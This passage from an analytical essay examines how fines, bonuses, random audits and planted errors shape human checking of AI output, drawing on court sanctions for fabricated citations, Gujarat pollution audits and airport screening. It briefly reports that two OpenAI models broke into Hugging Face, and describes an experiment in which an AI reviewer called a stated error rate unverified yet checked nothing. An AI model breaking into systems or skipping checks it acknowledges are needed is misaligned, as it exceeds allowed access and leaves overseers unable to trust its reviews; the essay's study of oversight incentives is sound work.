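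The EU's AI Office will have to rely on this kind of choice. Its unit for evaluating AI models had 36 staff when its new powers began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission's information was no better than the Gujarat board's. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Yicai's article reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened separate channels for public complaints, reports from companies that build on other firms' models, and whistleblower tips.

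## Why penalties per error weaken as AI improves

If people are fined for each error, they have a reason to check AI output only when they think it may contain one. As AI programs make fewer errors, skipping a check is less likely to lead to a fine, so the same fine produces less checking.

A short calculation shows how quickly effort falls. Suppose the AI gets a document wrong with probability *p*. The checker chooses what share of errors to catch, *e*, at a cost of *e*²/2 in time, so each improvement in the catch rate costs more than the one before. If the expected penalty for a missed error is *F*, fines and time together cost the checker an average of

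*p*(1 − *e*)*F* + *e*²/2.

Raising *e* slightly reduces expected fines at a rate of *pF* and increases checking time at a rate of *e*. The checker therefore chooses *e* = *pF*, or *e* = 1 if *pF* is greater than 1. With an expected penalty *F* of 5, the checker catches half of the errors when the AI's error rate *p* is 10 percent, but only one in 20 when it is 1 percent. At the lower error rate, the expected penalty would have to be 50 for the checker to catch half of the errors again.

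| Documents the AI gets wrong | Errors the checker catches | Errors left in 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | 500 |
| 5% | 25% | 375 |
| 1% | 5% | 95 |

In this example, better AI at first makes the finished documents worse. When the AI's error rate falls from 20 to 10 percent, the checker puts in less effort, and 500 errors get through where none did before. Further improvements reduce the errors that get through, but more slowly than they reduce the AI's errors.

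With an expected fine of $450 per invented case, a lawyer who skips a lookup loses an average of about $112 if 25 percent of citations are false, as in the early versions of ChatGPT that Liu and colleagues tested. At the mid-2024 version's rate of 1.23 percent, the average loss is $5.54. The fine alone justifies a $35 lookup only at the 25 percent rate. If the lawyer would also have to spend $8,000 rewriting a struck brief, the lookup is worth paying for at either rate.

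One useful side effect of this decline is that checkers have more time for reading when invented cases are rarer. In the earlier example, a checker with one hour and an expected penalty of $450 per easy error did no reading. If only one draft in five contained such an error, the same checker would read for 34 minutes.

### Does less checking matter?

Checking less because the AI has improved may be the right choice. If the expected penalty for a missed error equals the harm it causes, the checker's choice also minimizes the total of harm and checking time. People check too little when the expected penalty is lower than the harm, which is likely for subtle errors because readers miss most of them.

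Suppose a missed error does harm of 50 but carries an expected penalty of only 5. At a 10 percent error rate, the checker catches half the errors, and the total loss from harm and checking time is about 2.6 per document. Catching every error would reduce that loss to 0.5, the lowest possible. At a 1 percent error rate, the checker almost stops checking, but the total loss is only 0.48, compared with a minimum of about 0.38. The avoidable loss per document therefore falls from about 2.1 to 0.1.

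So for any one document, weak penalties matter less as AI improves. They could still do more harm overall if people trusted AI with more serious work or used it for many more documents, though in this example the number of documents would have to grow about 21-fold. In an example of growing volume from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so the agency approves 50 percent more harmful applications.

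### The contracting paradox

Employers face the same problem when they pay people to supervise AI. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, named it the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper. If the AI is almost always right, a reviewer can approve everything and still have an excellent record, so employers have to pay more and more to get careful review. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm may then sensibly delay better AI, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps its staff engaged. It may do so even when people and AI working together would produce the best results.

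Dell'Acqua developed an earlier version of this idea in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which modelled people who try less hard as their AI becomes more accurate. The paper concluded that people can get worse results with a better algorithm.

Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that AI with predictable weaknesses is cheaper to supervise. Suppose an AI makes an average of two errors in 100 documents and the expected penalty is again 5. If the errors could be anywhere, the checker catches 10 percent of them. If the average is still two but the checker knows that both kinds of error occur only in ten difficult documents, the error rate in those ten is 20 percent, and the checker catches every error there and ignores the other 90 documents.

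Yin, Su and Li (2026) worked out how fast the payments must grow in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a worker receives an AI answer that is wrong with probability *p* and decides how hard to look for a mistake. The employer cannot see this effort, so pay depends on whether the final answers are correct. If the employer pays a bonus *R* for each correct answer and effort costs *e*²/2 as before, the worker chooses *e* = *pR*. To keep the worker catching half the errors, the employer needs a bonus of 5 when the AI errs 10 percent of the time and 50 when it errs 1 percent of the time. The employer also pays this bonus almost every time, since most answers would have been correct without checking.

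Their first theorem covers every scheme in which pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers and the worker is neutral about risk. To keep effort above some chosen level, the expected payment must be at least

*C* / *p*,

where *C* depends on that level. A tenfold drop in the AI's error rate therefore raises the minimum payment tenfold.

The second theorem covers more elaborate schemes, including random spot checks, bonuses for a whole batch and comparisons with other workers. It requires only that pay depends on which answers are correct and that another correct answer never lowers it. For a risk-neutral worker, the minimum payment still grows in proportion to log(1/*p*), and for a risk-averse worker it can grow faster. This growth is much slower, since cutting the error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent only doubles log(1/*p*), but it has no upper limit. Both theorems give minimums,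 so a real scheme may cost more.

The proofs assume that the worker has a fixed number of similar tasks, knows how often the AI errs, cares only about money and effort, and never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. A proud or conscientious reviewer would need less money than the theorems imply, while one who misjudges the AI might need more. The most important assumption for a comparison with courts is that the employer can withhold all pay but cannot fine the worker.

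### Fines instead of payments

A fine removes that last restriction and changes the result considerably. In the same example, a fine for each missed error has to grow as fast as a bonus for each correct answer, but the worker pays the fine only when an error gets through, which happens less often as the AI improves. The table shows what it takes to keep a worker catching half of the errors, assuming somebody finds every error the worker misses.

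| AI error rate | Bonus per correct answer | Average bonus paid per document | Fine per missed error | Average fine paid per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 500 | 0.25 |

An employer could cover the average fine and the worker's effort at every error rate by adding a wage of 0.375 per document. The theorems therefore do not show that fines become unaffordable as AI improves.

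Fines fail for a different reason. Someone has to be willing to impose them and able to collect them. To make up for the drop in false citations from 25 percent to 1.23 percent, Oregon would have to raise its $500 fine to about $10,000 per invented case, as much as the *Doiban* lawyer paid for the whole brief. Few judges would impose that much for a single honest mistake, and many people who represent themselves could not pay it.

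Once the fine reaches its limit, the checker's effort falls in proportion to the AI's error rate, whatever that limit is. The same reasoning applies to a suspension or a lost case, though the limit may be higher. A very large fine may also lead risk-averse people to refuse the work or do it without AI. Yin and colleagues instead propose planting errors, so that careful workers have something to find however good the AI is.

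### When checking stops altogether

In the formula *e* = *pF*, effort shrinks but never quite reaches zero, because the first bit of checking costs almost nothing. Real checks usually have a cost from the start, since a lawyer has to open a case and find the right page before learning anything. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, used the exponential search curve from the earlier example of a checker with one hour and found an error rate below which a sensible person does no checking:

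*q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*).

Here *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is present, *R* is the time it takes to repair it, and *c* is the time people lose later if the checker misses it. If finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten minutes, and people lose ten hours when it is missed, the threshold is about 0.85 percent.

When the AI's error rate is above the threshold, the checker leaves errors in 0.85 percent of documents, whether the AI errs in 30 percent of them or 2 percent. Better AI saves checking time in this range but does not make the finished work more accurate. Accuracy improves only once the AI's error rate falls below the threshold, when nobody checks. The constant 0.85 percent depends on the search curve, and Lijo found that the rate drifts under other curves.

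Lijo's *c* includes costs that fall on other people. If the expected penalty makes the checker bear only one hour of the ten-hour cost, the threshold rises from 0.85 percent to 10 percent. The checker would then approve everything from an AI that gets 9 percent of documents wrong. A penalty that is too low therefore ends checking much sooner, while the AI still makes many errors.

Lijo also ran an experiment in which AI programs did the checking. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short business briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as a loss of three minutes and each missed error as a loss of ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained an error. When told truthfully that 2 percent did, it checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews. At 5 percent it checked every figure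 in 54 percent of them, and at 10 percent or more it always checked every figure.

False information about the error rate let many errors through. When 30 percent of the drafts contained an error but Lijo told the AI reviewer that the rate was 3 percent, wrong figures stayed in 22.5 percent of the briefs, compared with none when he gave the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference, and in 26 of 40 reviews the AI reviewer wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. These results come from one AI model that was given exact costs, so they show what a checker who calculates will do but are weak evidence about lawyers.

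People usually have to estimate the error rate, and a low rate takes a lot of checking to confirm. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 checked drafts without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that an AI errs in fewer than 0.85 percent of drafts. Someone who stops checking also stops collecting this evidence, and may not notice if a new version of the AI is worse. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that such misjudgements help determine whether better AI leads to better work.

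### Small differences in skill

The point at which checking stops also depends on how good the checker is. In the model by Huang and colleagues, where workers can also do the task by hand, checking the AI's work is worth starting only if

AI error rate × value of fixing an error × checking skill > cost of the first bit of checking.

If the AI's error rate halves, a worker needs twice the skill for checking to be worthwhile. As AI improves, more workers therefore check nothing. In the basic model, workers just above the skill threshold check only a little, so their work differs little from that of colleagues just below it. The amount of checking could jump at the threshold if a check has to reach a certain depth before it reveals anything.

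The model's sharpest jumps occur when people stop doing the work themselves. Using payoffs from Huang and colleagues' illustration, suppose a success is worth 8 to the worker and a failure is worth -6. The worker is right 75 percent of the time by hand, with effort that reduces the payoff by 1, and checks too poorly for checking to be worthwhile. Working by hand is then worth 3.5. Accepting unchecked work from an AI that is right 65 percent of the time is worth 3.1, so the worker keeps working by hand. If the AI improves to 68 percent, accepting its work is worth 3.52. The improvement therefore leads the worker to switch, and the share of correct work falls from 75 to 68 percent.

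A somewhat higher penalty would prevent this. If the penalty per failure were 7 instead of 6, working by hand would again be slightly more attractive. The penalty works here because the worker is still more accurate than the AI and errors are common.

Greater checking skill can also slightly reduce the share of correct work. When the AI is right 65 percent of the time, a small gain in skill can lead the same worker to switch from doing everything by hand to using the AI and catching about 35 percent of its errors. The worker saves effort but misses most of the AI's mistakes, so the share of correct work falls from 75 to about 74 percent.

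Huang and colleagues use the records of one clinician who read chest X-rays to show how their model could be fitted to real data. Of 38 cases, the clinician working alone got every finding right in 17, the AI in 14, and the clinician with AI help in 15. Using the AI cut the time per case by about a third. In the model's terms, the clinician caught only about 9 percent of the AI's errors. The clinician's two-case drop with AI help could easily be chance, and the researchers present the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

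Two other effects could make rare errors harder to catch, even for someone who wants to find them. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so a given amount of effort may catch fewer errors as AI improves. People may also lose the skill to recognise an error. In the model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), workers learn from cases where the AI fails and forget when they rely on it. If they learn and forget at the same rate and the AI fails 10 percent of the time, they must work without relying on it in 91 percent of cases to keep their skill. If it fails 1 percent of the time, that share rises to 99 percent, which few employers would accept after buying an AI system.

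### Do fines make people catch AI errors?

No published experiment seems to have fined people for each AI error they missed while varying how often the AI erred. The closest is *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which asked people six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let some of them see answers from an AI program that was almost always wrong. In three of the studies, with about 2,500 participants in total, half the people earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and lost nothing for saying "I don't know".

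Among people with access to the AI, the money raised the share of correct answers from 10 to 17 percent in the first study, from 11 to 16 percent in the second, and from 7 to 14 percent in the third. In the two studies where people could choose whether to consult the AI, those with money at stake consulted it less often. But they still trusted it too much. In the second study, people with money at stake said "I don't know" to 8 percent of the questions if they had the AI and to 41 percent if they did not.

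So a small fine, combined with an equal reward, can make people more sceptical of AI. But the conditions strongly favoured this result. The AI was wrong nearly every time and the researchers caught every wrong answer, so people gained by ignoring the AI on almost every question. A lawyer using a program that is wrong once in 100 citations has far less to gain from scepticism. The design also cannot separate the effect of the fine from that of the reward.

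Other ways of raising the stakes have worked less well. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) asked 52 people to diagnose a made-up disease in computer-generated creatures, with advice from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group was told the disease was life-threatening and could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90 percent. The other was told the disease was mild and could lose £1.50 if their accuracy fell below 75 percent. The higher-stakes group took longer to decide but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the AI's wrong advice. Johnson suggests that people unsure of their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure.

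The experiment was small, and the threat applied to overall accuracy instead of each error. It still gives courts reason to doubt that fines will prevent subtle errors, because a fine can make people spend more time on a difficult judgement but doesn't give them the skill to make it well.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who fact-checked AI-generated text earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80 percent accuracy. Overall accuracy did not improve. The bonus appeared to help on harder items, where the AI had been wrong and extra effort should matter most, but the statistical evidence for this improvement is borderline.

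### Paying for effort where it helps

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested whether a more precisely aimed incentive works better. They start from a simple rule. Let *P*(AI) and *P*(H) be the chances that the AI and the person are right, *λ* the cost of working out the answer, *γ* the reward for a correct answer and *β* the penalty for a wrong one. A person who cares only about money and effort will accept the AI's answer whenever

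*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*).

If people earn 6 pence for a right answer, face no penalty for a wrong one and value the effort they save at 1 penny, they will accept the AI's answer even when it is up to 17 percentage points less likely than their own to be right. Adding a 6-pence fine for wrong answers halves that margin to about 8 points. Under this rule, a fine has the same effect as raising the reward by the same amount.

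The experiment itself used bonuses and no fines. Its 180 participants had five minutes to identify the objects in 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they saw the AI's answer and how confident the AI was, and then chose to accept the answer or solve the task themselves. The researchers divided them into three groups of 60 with the same maximum payout of £1.80:

- The first group earned 6 pence for any correct answer.
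- The second earned 3 pence for a correct answer, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they had chosen to solve it themselves.
- The third earned 3 pence for a correct answer, plus 6 pence for solving it themselves, but only on photographs where the AI had low confidence.

| Result | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
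| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve it but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Photographs completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The flat bonus made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer openly, but no more accurate. Many chose to solve the task and then gave the answer the AI had just shown them. Some of these matches must have been honest, since people who attempt more of the photographs will agree with the AI more often. But several participants admitted choosing to solve tasks for the money when they already agreed with the AI.

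The targeted bonus did best on the photographs it was meant for, which people usually identify better than the AI. But with this bonus, participants found the work more mentally demanding, completed fewer photographs, and accepted the AI's answer less often even where it was usually better than theirs.

The changes in behaviour are large enough to trust, but the changes in accuracy are not. The overall differences in accuracy are about a tenth of the normal variation between participants, too small for a standard comparison of two groups of 60 to distinguish from chance. Holstein and colleagues report them as statistically significant after giving more weight to participants with more precise results. Even the rise from 49.9 to 57.3 percent is about a quarter of the normal variation, and confirming it would require a larger experiment.

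Courts could repeat the mistake of the flat bonus if they rewarded lawyers for certifying that they had read every case. Signing a certificate is as easy as clicking "solve", and is no better evidence that the person did the work. The targeted bonus would be harder to copy because it relied on an AI that could identify when it was likely to be wrong. A legal research program may describe a real case wrongly without any such warning, leaving lawyers with no better idea of which cases to read.

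## Designing penalties that reach subtle errors

Lawyers have little reason to look for misdescribed cases when readers find so few of them. A court can impose a larger penalty for each one it finds, or read more closely to find more. It can also penalise lawyers for not checking, even if no error is found. Employers and regulators have the same options, and employers can also plant errors to test whether staff check.

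### Fines scaled to the chance of detection

If an error does harm *H* and readers find it with probability *d*, a fine of

*H* / *d*

makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. A misdescribed case that does $600 of harm and that readers find one time in ten would carry a fine of $6,000. The idea has been around since the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, according to Hylton and Miceli (2002), in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*

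The formula is harder to apply when some errors of a given type are easier to notice than others. Suppose a slight overstatement does $600 of harm and readers find it one time in ten, while a description that states the opposite of what the judges decided does $1,000 of harm and readers find it half the time. If the two are equally common, readers find 30 percent of them overall. A court could use these numbers in several ways.

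| How the court sets the fine | Fine for overstatement | Fine for reversal | Expected penalty for overstatement | Expected penalty for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm ÷ that error's own detection rate | $6,000 | $2,000 | $600 | $1,000 |
| Harm ÷ average detection rate | $2,000 | $3,333 | $200 | $1,667 |
| Average harm ÷ average detection rate | $2,667 | $2,667 | $267 | $1,333 |

Only the top row makes each expected penalty match the harm, but it fines the milder error three times as heavily, which few judges would want to justify to the lawyer being fined. The legal scholar Craswell (1999) compared these methods in *Deterrence and Damages*. He concluded that dividing harm by the probability of punishment generally fails to give the best deterrence when a court uses an average probability or a constant fine, because better behaviour usually also lowers the chance of punishment. With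 the single fine of $2,667, a lawyer who softens a reversal into an overstatement cuts the expected fine by $1,067 but the harm by only $400. Correcting the overstatement as well would remove another $600 of harm but save only $267, so the lawyer has much more reason to make the error less visible than to finish removing it.

The court also has to know *d*, and nobody has measured it for misdescribed cases. If readers find one in 20 of these errors instead of one in ten, the $6,000 fine produces an expected penalty of $300, half the harm. Many people also could not pay $6,000. For someone who can pay only $300, the expected penalty at one in ten is $30, even if the court sets the fine at $6,000.

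A larger fine also makes a wrongful finding more costly. Suppose judges read one case in ten and, when they do, call a fair but arguable paraphrase false one time in 20. The expected fine for each such paraphrase is then $30 if the fine is $6,000, compared with $5 at Oregon's $1,000. A lawyer with ten of them might drop some good arguments to be safe. Lawyers would also have more reason to fight each finding, as Florida drivers did when officers charged them the full speeding fine.

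Finally, the chance of detection can change with the fine. If the money goes to the opponent, a $6,000 award would persuade more opponents to read the cited cases. If they then found half of the errors, the expected penalty would be $3,000, five times the harm. The formula would now give $1,200, but an award that small would lead some opponents to stop checking. Hylton and Miceli conclude that the simple formula does not fit civil damages, because the right multiplier also depends on how many lawsuits it prompts and what they cost.

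Larger penalties can also reduce detection. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models one AI program that answers questions and another that decides whether to audit the answers. The auditor gains reward for catching a wrong answer but loses reward for every audit and every false alarm. If a heavy penalty makes wrong answers rare, the auditor catches few and audits less. When neither program can gain by changing its behaviour, doubling the gap between the reward for a good answer and the penalty for a bad one halves the audit rate and leaves the error rate unchanged.

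In this model, the error rate depends on what the auditor earns and pays. Suppose an opponent pays $100 to read a case and earns $1,000 for finding a misdescription. Reading is profitable only if more than 10 percent of the cases are misdescribed, so errors settle at about that rate, even if the court adds a large fine of its own. Agarwal and colleagues found that this balance is not stable and instead kept adjusting the rewards during training, which reduced false answers on programming tests by as much as 52 percent. A court can't revise its fines every week, but it can stop people who profit from audits from deciding when to audit.

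### Close reading of a random sample

A court could have a clerk read every case cited in a random fifth of its briefs, however rare errors become. If the clerk finds nine in ten misdescribed cases, and readers of the other briefs still find one in ten, overall detection is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26 percent.

The fine for $600 of harm falls from $6,000 to about $2,300. The court would have to charge about $1,730 per misdescription, instead of $4,500, to match the $450 expected penalty for an invented case. If the two expected penalties were equal, the checker in the earlier example, who has one hour, would read for 21 minutes instead of not reading at all.

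The best evidence for this approach comes from an experiment in Gujarat that ran alongside the one on extra inspections. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom they choose and pay. Before the experiment, auditors said a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

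Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into 233 that used the new system and 240 that kept the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
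- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, or back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

False reporting fell sharply. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of the legal maximum.

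| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks for airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The same audit firms reported more honestly at plants in the new system than in the old one, so the improvement did not depend on attracting better firms. However, auditors in the new system still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the back-checks found.

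Pollution at the plants with the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the normal variation between readings. A few very high readings at plants in the old system account for part of that difference. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the board reserved severe penalties for extreme polluters. It threatened closure or cut off power for over 70 percent of readings above ten times the legal limit, but for less than 10 percent of those under one and a half times the limit.

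Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. But reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the money mattered. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300. The board's revised rules of January 2015 provided for random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

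An employer that chooses and pays the auditor of its own hiring software is using the old Gujarat arrangement, and a regulator could replace it with the new one. For courts, the experiment supports rechecking a sample of the work, but suggests that rechecking will change little unless a meaningful penalty follows. If a court audited briefs but didn't count misdescribed cases when calculating the penalty, it would learn more about its lawyers without giving them a reason to read the cases they cite.

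Legal audits are harder in one respect, because two clerks can honestly disagree about whether a paraphrase is accurate. The engineering colleges used the same instruments as the auditors, so anyone could compare the two numbers. A court could impose fines only for descriptions that two readers independently call false, though that would double the reading. At ten minutes per case, one clerk needs nearly seven hours to check a brief with 40 citations, and about 133 hours to check a fifth of 100 such briefs.

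Software could cut those hours, and so could checking only the most suspicious briefs. But scaled fines depend on the ordinary detection rate, which only a random sample can supply. If clerks find 20 misdescribed cases in the sample and opponents had already pointed out two of them, that rate is about one in ten.

### Planted errors

An employer can give reviewers a reason to check even a very accurate AI by planting errors in some of its drafts and paying a bonus for each one they correct. Yin and colleagues, whose impossibility results cover pay that depends only on correct answers, call these drafts sentinels.

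Let *ρ* be the share of documents with a planted error and *b* the bonus for correcting it. If catching a share *e* of errors again costs the reviewer *e*²/2, the reviewer's average gain per document is

*ρeb* − *e*²/2,

which is largest when

*e* = *ρb*.

If 5 percent of documents contain a planted error and the reviewer earns a bonus of 10 for each one caught, the reviewer catches half of all errors. The AI's own error rate is not in the formula, so effort stays at 0.5 whether the AI errs in one document in ten or one in a thousand. The employer pays an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per document. Getting the same effort with a bonus on every correct answer would cost 49.75 per document when the AI errs 1 percent of the time. A fine of 10 for each missed planted error would produce the same effort as the bonus for catching one.

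This depends on the reviewer not knowing which documents contain planted errors. If an ordinary document seems only 80 percent as likely to contain one as it should, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A reviewer who can recognise every planted error will ignore the rest of the documents. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to create convincing errors. An employer can alter correct AI answers, which is easy in bulk but may produce mistakes the AI would never make. Or it can reuse real AI mistakes that someone has already corrected, which look natural but are in limited supply. For harder tasks, the employer can offer a larger bonus or plant errors more often.

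The researchers tested their method with simulated workers who labelled data. It needed about 80 percent less money than the alternatives to estimate approval ratings in a political survey with the same precision. It still outperformed them when the simulated workers responded to the bonus only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as expected. Since no people took part, these results show how the method performs if people behave roughly as the model assumes.

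#### Do planted errors help people find real ones?

Searchers miss a larger share of targets when 2 percent of images contain one than when 50 percent do, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding trials with a planted target helps. Students in the study searched for a letter among similar shapes.

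In their fourth experiment, 81 students searched for a T or an O, each of which appeared in a tenth of the ordinary trials. The planted trials raised the detection rate for the ordinary targets from 68.7 to 74.4 percent. Detection rose by about 8 percentage points for the letter that appeared in four-fifths of the planted trials and by 3 points for the other letter, though the smaller rise could be chance. The planted trials helped even when nobody told the students whether they had found the target, apparently by making targets seem more common.

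An earlier experiment with 160 students is more relevant to subtle errors. Students who saw only one of the two letters in the planted trials became better at finding that letter but not the other. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain this. An employer that planted only invented cases would therefore probably train its reviewers to look for invented cases. To get them to read the cases, it would have to plant real ones with false descriptions and vary the kind of falsehood. However, finding letters on a screen is very different from checking legal argument, and the students had no money at stake.

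For years, airports have planted threats using software that adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards notifies the screener that the threat was not real. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners at airports with such a system detected more threats than screeners at airports without one. The airports may have differed in other ways, and much of the performance data is secret. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who miss too many planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

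Some of the planted threats are easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers found that 34 percent had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 percent for images of loose items in trays but only 8 percent for images of bags.

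Such flaws can make screeners look better than they are. Screeners at this airport caught 88 percent of planted threats. If they caught every unrealistic one, they caught only about 82 percent of the realistic ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues also warn that screeners might start looking for the flaws instead of the threats. A reviewer of AI drafts could do the same if every planted case had an odd name or unusual formatting.

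A law firm could plant errors fairly easily if it kept a list and removed every one before filing. A court could hardly do this to lawyers, because it does not control their AI programs and cannot put false law into a brief that a judge will read. It could, however, plant errors in the AI summaries that its own clerks check. A regulator could test human oversight of AI by having a company show its overseers some wrong recommendations and count how many they override.

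### Penalties for a missing check

A court could require lawyers to record how they checked each citation and fine them for any record they cannot produce, whether or not the citation is wrong. The expected fine for skipping a check would then not depend on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI program misdescribes 1 percent of cases, readers find a tenth of the misdescriptions, and the court fines the lawyer $1,000 for each one found. Skipping a check costs the lawyer an average of 0.01 × 0.1 × $1,000 = $1. If the court instead asks for the record on one citation in five and charges $1,000 for each one missing, skipping a check costs an average of $200, which is enough to justify spending $100 worth of time reading the case.

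Requiring records for every case may also lead to too much checking. If each misdescription does $600 of harm, reading a case from that program costs $100 and prevents at most $6 of harm on average. A court could avoid much of this waste by requiring records only for the cases the argument depends on.

A signature proves as little about checking as a click did in Holstein and colleagues' flat-bonus group, and a database log shows that somebody opened a case but not that they read it. A more useful record would quote the sentence in each decision that supports the lawyer's description. A clerk could search for the sentence in seconds and compare it with the brief in a minute or two, which would make many subtle errors much easier to detect. An AI program could fill in these records too, and GPT-5 invented a supporting sentence in one of Verma's tests. A text search would expose an invented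 sentence, but not a genuine one taken out of context, such as one in which the judges set out an argument before rejecting it.

No experiment appears to have tested such records on people who check AI output. The clearest warning about them comes from the old audit system in Gujarat. Auditors had to visit each plant three times a year and fill in a standard report. Each team needed four qualified members and could audit no more than 15 plants, and the board could revoke auditors' licences for a false report. Despite these demanding rules, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The reports became much more accurate once auditors were paid independently and expected somebody to repeat their measurements.

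A lawyer who records reading a case they never opened has lied to the court, and judges punish lying far more severely than the carelessness that may explain a missed error. This risk should make some lawyers hesitate before they fill in the form without opening the case. But at two minutes each, 40 records take 80 minutes, and a lawyer with one free evening may take that time from the reading.

### Fixed fines, discretion and credit for correction

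A court could also combine fixed and variable penalties, as British regulators can. It could set a fixed penalty of $500 for each invented case and let the judge decide the penalty for each misdescribed one. The judge could then impose a small penalty for a slight overstatement in a footnote and a large one for claiming that the case the whole argument depends on was decided the opposite way.

This design's main weakness is that a busy judge may impose the fixed fines and never get to the rest. It would help to set a minimum penalty for any misdescription the judge finds, and to order the lawyer to pay for the opponent's time, which gives the opponent a reason to do the reading. Neither measure makes the judge look for misdescriptions, so this design needs close reading of a sample more than the others do. The fixed fine should also be moderate, because in the earlier example a checker with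 one hour stopped reading altogether once the expected penalty for an easy error passed about $335.

#### How large should the credit be?

A lawyer who discovers an error after filing can admit it or hope that nobody notices. If the court charges a fraction *r* of the fine for an error that the lawyer corrects unprompted, a lawyer who cares only about fines will correct it when

*r* < *d*.

Halving the fine gives a lawyer a financial reason to correct an invented case that readers find nine times in ten, because correcting it costs $250 and staying silent costs an average of $450. The same discount is too small for a misdescribed case that readers find one time in ten, because correcting it costs $500 and staying silent costs an average of $100. The court would have to waive more than 90 percent of that fine to make correction the less expensive choice, so it may as well waive all of it.

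Waiving the fine for errors withdrawn within a week of filing would also give lawyers more time. A lawyer who ran out of time on the night of the deadline could finish reading over the following days and withdraw any errors they found. In the earlier example, a second hour was enough to get the checker reading again. Some lawyers would leave all the checking until after filing, so the grace period should end before the opponent has done much work on a reply.

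The credit should also end once somebody else points out the error. Rule 11's 21-day safe harbor instead starts when the opponent complains. It saves courts a lot of disputes, but it gives lawyers little reason to look for errors themselves.

Lawyers should receive credit only if they make a real correction, which the lawyer in Brinsa's account did not do. A court could require the lawyer to recheck the whole brief and list every change, and deny credit to anyone who has received it before. Florida's discounts on speeding penalties reduced safety, but a lawyer who corrects an error early prevents most of the harm.

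#### Caps and percentage reductions

Under a cap like Oregon's, errors beyond the limit cost the lawyer nothing extra. A cap also weakens the incentive to check when a lawyer thinks a brief might reach it. If the lawyer believes there is a 40 percent chance that fines for other errors will reach the cap, catching an error that carries a $1,000 fine saves an expected $600.

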